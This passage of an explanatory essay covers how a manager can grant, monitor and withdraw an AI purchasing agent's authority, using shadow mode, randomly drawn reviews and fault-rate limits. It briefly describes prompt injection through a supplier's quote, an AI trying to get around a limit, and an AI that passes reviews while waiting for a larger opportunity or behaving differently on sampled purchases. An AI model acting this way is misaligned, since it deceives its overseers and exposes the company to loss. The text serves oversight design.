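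A good record is also little evidence of how an agent will respond to attacks. The software developer Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant approval prompts but worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A purchasing agent that has made 1,000 sound contracts could still follow an instruction hidden in the next supplier's quote.

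### Matching authority to the task

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a different basis for changing authority, arguing that the level of oversight should vary with the task. They list 11 relevant task characteristics, including how much harm a failure would do, how easy the result is to check, and whether it can be undone. Easily checked tasks require little trust in whoever does them, while irreversible ones, such as making a financial trade or emailing a customer, call for tighter limits.

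Full auto-approval ignores these distinctions because it applies to everything the agent does in a session. Among businesses that build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. This may still be consistent with the DeepMind proposal, since a complex task can be harmless and only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared irreversible. The two companies agree that requiring approval for every action is a poor general rule. Anthropic stresses whether people are in a position to intervene, while Tomašev and colleagues would use the nature of the task to decide when someone must intervene.

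They also consider AIs that pass work to other AIs. In a long chain, each agent may carry out any instruction that looks acceptable, so a small misunderstanding by the first agent can reach the last one unquestioned. They want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and stop to ask. If the manager's purchasing agent starts to use a negotiating agent, she should therefore treat the negotiating agent as new, because the purchasing agent's record doesn't cover it.

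### A review schedule for the purchasing agent

The manager can put these ideas together by reviewing price and serious faults separately, because they need very different amounts of evidence.

| When | What she does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first live purchase | Runs the AI in shadow mode on 100 purchases | Delegates a kind of purchase only if the AI's typical error is clearly below her own |
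| Every month | Reviews 25 purchases, drawn at random after the AI has made them | Investigates if the average gap has moved by more than $400 |
| Every quarter | Counts contracts without a serious fault, and compares the AI's stated confidence with its results | Raises or lowers the limit on risky contracts |
| After a vendor update, or when the AI starts using another agent | Returns to shadow mode for 25 purchases | Restores authority if the gap is unchanged |
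| After a serious fault or an attempt to get around a limit | Withdraws authority at once | Goes back to the first row once she knows the cause |

The $400 limit is three standard errors, given the $600 scatter in her log. A limit of two standard errors would catch changes sooner, but with 12 reviews a year, it would raise her chance of at least one false alarm a year from about 3 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. If an update raised the bias from $1,000 to $1,500, a single monthly review would catch it about three times in four. Drawing the sample afterwards prevents the AI from treating the sampled purchases differently.

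She can raise the limit as the AI signs more contracts without a serious fault. After n contracts with no serious fault, she can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such faults is below about 3/n. If the company will accept an expected loss of $30 per contract from them, the AI may sign contracts that could do up to $10 × n of damage. After 100 contracts without a serious fault, it may sign subscriptions that could lose the company up to $1,000, and after 1,000 the limit is $10,000.

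This formula assumes that the AI's future contracts will resemble its past ones, so the record should come from contracts with stakes similar to those it will handle next. An AI that was waiting for a larger opportunity would pass every review until it got one. Contracts that could do severe and irreversible damage should therefore stay with a person, no matter how long the AI's record is.

Whenever the manager withdraws authority, she should keep the AI running in shadow mode. Otherwise she will get no new evidence for deciding whether to trust it again.
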